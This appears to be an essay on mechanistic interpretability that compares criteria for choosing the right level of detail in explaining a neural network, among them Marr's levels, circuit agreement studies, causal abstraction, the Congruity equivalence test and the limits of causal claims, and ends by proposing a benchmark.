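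The neuroscientist David Marr proposed the best-known scheme of levels, which distinguishes the problem a system solves (the computational level), the steps it takes (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry them out (the implementation level). *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) recounts his example of bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how. The small network can have a true description at all three of Marr's levels. These might be "report whether exactly one input is on", "check for 'at least one' and 'not both', then combine them", and a list of neurons and weights.

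*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability mainly at Marr's implementation level. Attention heads and neurons both belong to that level, so Marr's scheme is of limited help with granularity.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own explanation in terms of ion channels. They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. They argue that feature splitting looks like a failure mainly to people who assume there is one true set of features to find.

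Pluralism still needs a way to rule out contradictions. Causal abstraction provides one, because a coarse explanation that is an exact abstraction of a finer one can't contradict it. "Not both" and "neither" each follow from the count of inputs, so both labels are consistent with the finer description. They conflict only if each is given as the gate the neuron computes. Pluralism has to allow some disagreement between approximate explanations, since two that each predict the network correctly on 90 per cent of interventions could contradict each other on up to 20 per cent.

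The evidence is mixed on whether researchers who disagree about details would agree on a coarser account. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that varied in how common they were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on common and rare tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same tests can detect differences, since they found one in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. A single coarser account therefore seems to cover the Pythia circuits, even though they differ in detail.

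In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found much less agreement. Mahale examined whether two auditors with the same model and software would submit compatible reports under the European Union's AI Act. He analysed the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, and used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short claim. About half the combinations produced no circuit. Among the rest, pairs of combinations gave different claims 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common claim attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

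Coarser claims changed less often, but this is partly arithmetic, because merging categories can only reduce disagreement.

| Detail of the claim | Possible claims | Pairs that disagree | Share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model only | 3 | 57.3% | 86% |
| Adds the circuit's size | 9 | 73.2% | 82% |
| Adds the relevant part of the input | 12 | 76.8% | 84% |

The coarse claims were no more stable than the detailed ones when stability was measured relative to the maximum for each number of claims. The circuits also differed in function, with agreement barely above chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the inputs, whereas Mahale also varied the search, the ablation and the score. The score was the most influential choice, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed after it was standardised.

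### What each criterion leaves open

The criteria from the earlier sections favour different levels, and each depends on choices that it can't settle.

| Criterion | Direction it favours | What it leaves free | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained behaviour (faithfulness) | Finer, if size is a share of the network | The ablation, the measure of size and the minimum score | The researcher who runs the test |
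| L0 | Narrower features | The size of the dictionary and the acceptable error | The researcher who trains the dictionary |
| Description length | Either, often something in between | The code and the acceptable error | Whoever designs the code |
| IIA | Coarser, down to a model with no intermediate steps | The algorithm, the alignment map and the swaps | The researcher who proposes the explanation |
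| Prediction by users | Coarser for most people, finer for rare faults and perhaps for AI readers | The users, the questions and the time allowed | The study's designer, ideally with the users |

The entry for IIA includes the map because the rule for translating interventions is part of the explanation under test, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out. Sutter and colleagues showed how much an unrestricted map can do.

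Simply maximising each criterion would lead to very different places, from a copy of the whole network to a model with no intermediate steps.

### Combining the criteria

A natural response is to require several virtues at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the fullest version, a framework that draws on four philosophical accounts of good explanation. Besides accuracy and simplicity, its virtues include unification (covering many observations with the same account), fruitfulness (success on new cases), falsifiability, and an appeal to general laws. An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit increases

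$$\text{hv}(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity.

Their verdict on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is mixed. SAE explanations make testable predictions about new data, and one dictionary has to explain every activation in a layer. But the explanations are often easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the model's output and can be changed with little consequence, and because researchers often enlarge dictionaries without a clear justification. Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification and general laws, since most studies explain one task at a time and provide little information about parts that several tasks share.

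The framework excludes both extremes of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject a complete trace of the network's computation because it is extremely complex, predicts nothing new and is easy to vary. An explanation with no intermediate steps would also fail, because it describes no mechanism.

Comparing explanations by length and predictive accuracy doesn't decide between those at intermediate levels of detail. Suppose an account of attention heads takes 50 bits and predicts 80 per cent of new interventions, while an account of neurons takes 400 bits and predicts 95 per cent. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how much weight accuracy gets relative to brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict and that researchers may weight them according to their goals. Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary doesn't settle the choice either, because it requires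 only that no *small* edit would improve the explanation. The two accounts may be hundreds of edits apart, so both could meet this requirement.

Researchers also have to choose which virtues to assess. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none of four common families of methods meets all three. It fails SAEs on reproducibility and gives them only a "maybe" for falsifiability, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count as a strength of SAEs.

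Gauderis and colleagues combine only fidelity and description length, but they apply the fidelity threshold to every component, so that a reader of the explanation could reconstruct what each one does. This rules out a vague label such as "a mathematical function", which would be true of any component. But the user still chooses how much error to permit, how to measure it and which inputs to measure it on. Gauderis and colleagues also say that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities.

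Combining criteria helps by reducing the number of acceptable explanations, but researchers can still choose among those that remain. They must also decide how to weigh one criterion against another.

### When two networks share an explanation

Another way to test a level is to see whether an explanation carries over to other networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, doesn't require writing the explanations down.

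The test starts by making variants of each of the two networks, changing only parts outside the network's circuit, so each variant should have the same explanation as its original. It then measures how often a network's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If its own variant is closer only half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable and the score is 1. The score falls to 0.5 if its own variant is closer 75 per cent of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

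Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six algorithms with 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The sorting algorithms share an explanation at the level of "sort, then check" but not at the level of individual steps, and the congruity score partly reflects this.

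They also applied the test to language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is encouraging, but models in a family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. The test also relies on a circuit to determine which parts of a model can be changed, so any mistake in that circuit carries over to the test.

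Their theory explains why a shared explanation means less at a coarse level. Let $\kappa$ be the greatest distance between two networks that implement the same explanation. Under certain assumptions,

$$d(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}$$

where $d(A_1, A_2)$ is the distance between two explanations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the difference between the two networks' representations. A coarse explanation fits many different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and similar representations guarantee little. At the finest level, only the network itself fits and $\kappa$ is zero. Sun and Toneva conclude that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level. Their test can check whether two networks match at that level, but somebody still has to choose it.

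### How far a causal claim extends

The available evidence also limits how fine an explanation can be. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of claim, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. An observation can show that certain activations go with refusal. An intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim, that the model would have refused one particular request if an activation had been different, needs further assumptions about what stays fixed. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. A common example is calling a circuit "the" mechanism when an experiment has shown only that it is enough to produce the behaviour.

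Evidence may also fail to separate two variables. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, no analysis of those texts can show which direction represents sentiment. The researcher needs texts in which one changes without the other. Until then, the evidence supports only the coarser explanation, which identifies the two variables as a pair.

The amount of separation needed depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right group of dimensions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires individual dimensions. This fits the purpose view, but they object to judging explanations purely by success on a proxy task. Such success carries over to the real goal only if the test rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

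An experiment by Yavuz shows that an effect can generalise to new questions even when the obvious explanation of it is wrong. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 had a similar effect on ten new questions, so they seem to have something to do with capitals. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needs these neurons to answer, although nothing in the experiment suggests that they carry information about a particular capital.

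### A test with several known levels

A fair comparison of the four views needs networks with more than one correct explanation, all known in advance. The sorting networks of Sun and Toneva would be a good start. Each has a coarse explanation (sort, then check), a finer one (its particular way of sorting), and a still finer one (the compiled network's components). Researchers could add false explanations of similar size at each level, along with some that cut across the program's real steps. They should also include networks that learned the task through ordinary training, although their exact structure would be less certain.

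Researchers would rank all the explanations by each criterion, without using the original program. They would then measure how well each explanation predicts the effects of new interventions, and give the explanations to people with different questions to answer. One group might need to know whether a network will fail on longer lists, while another might need to know which component to repair.

| View | Result that would favour it | Result that would count against it |
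|---|---|---|
| Fidelity first | The explanations that best match the network also predict new interventions best, at every level | False explanations made of small parts match as well as true ones |
| Shortest description | The shortest adequate explanation is a true one under many reasonable codes | Small changes to the code move the choice to another level or to a false explanation |
| Causal structure | True explanations pass at each level, and those that cut across the program's steps fail clearly | False explanations pass with a simple map, or scores change smoothly with no sign of the program's levels |
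| The user's purpose | The most useful true explanation changes with the question | One level is best for every group |

These results could occur together. If the causal tests rejected every false explanation and users then preferred different true ones, causal structure would determine which levels are available, and users would choose among them according to their purpose. If one true explanation was also the shortest under most codes and the most useful for every group, that would be a good reason to call its level the right one for that network.
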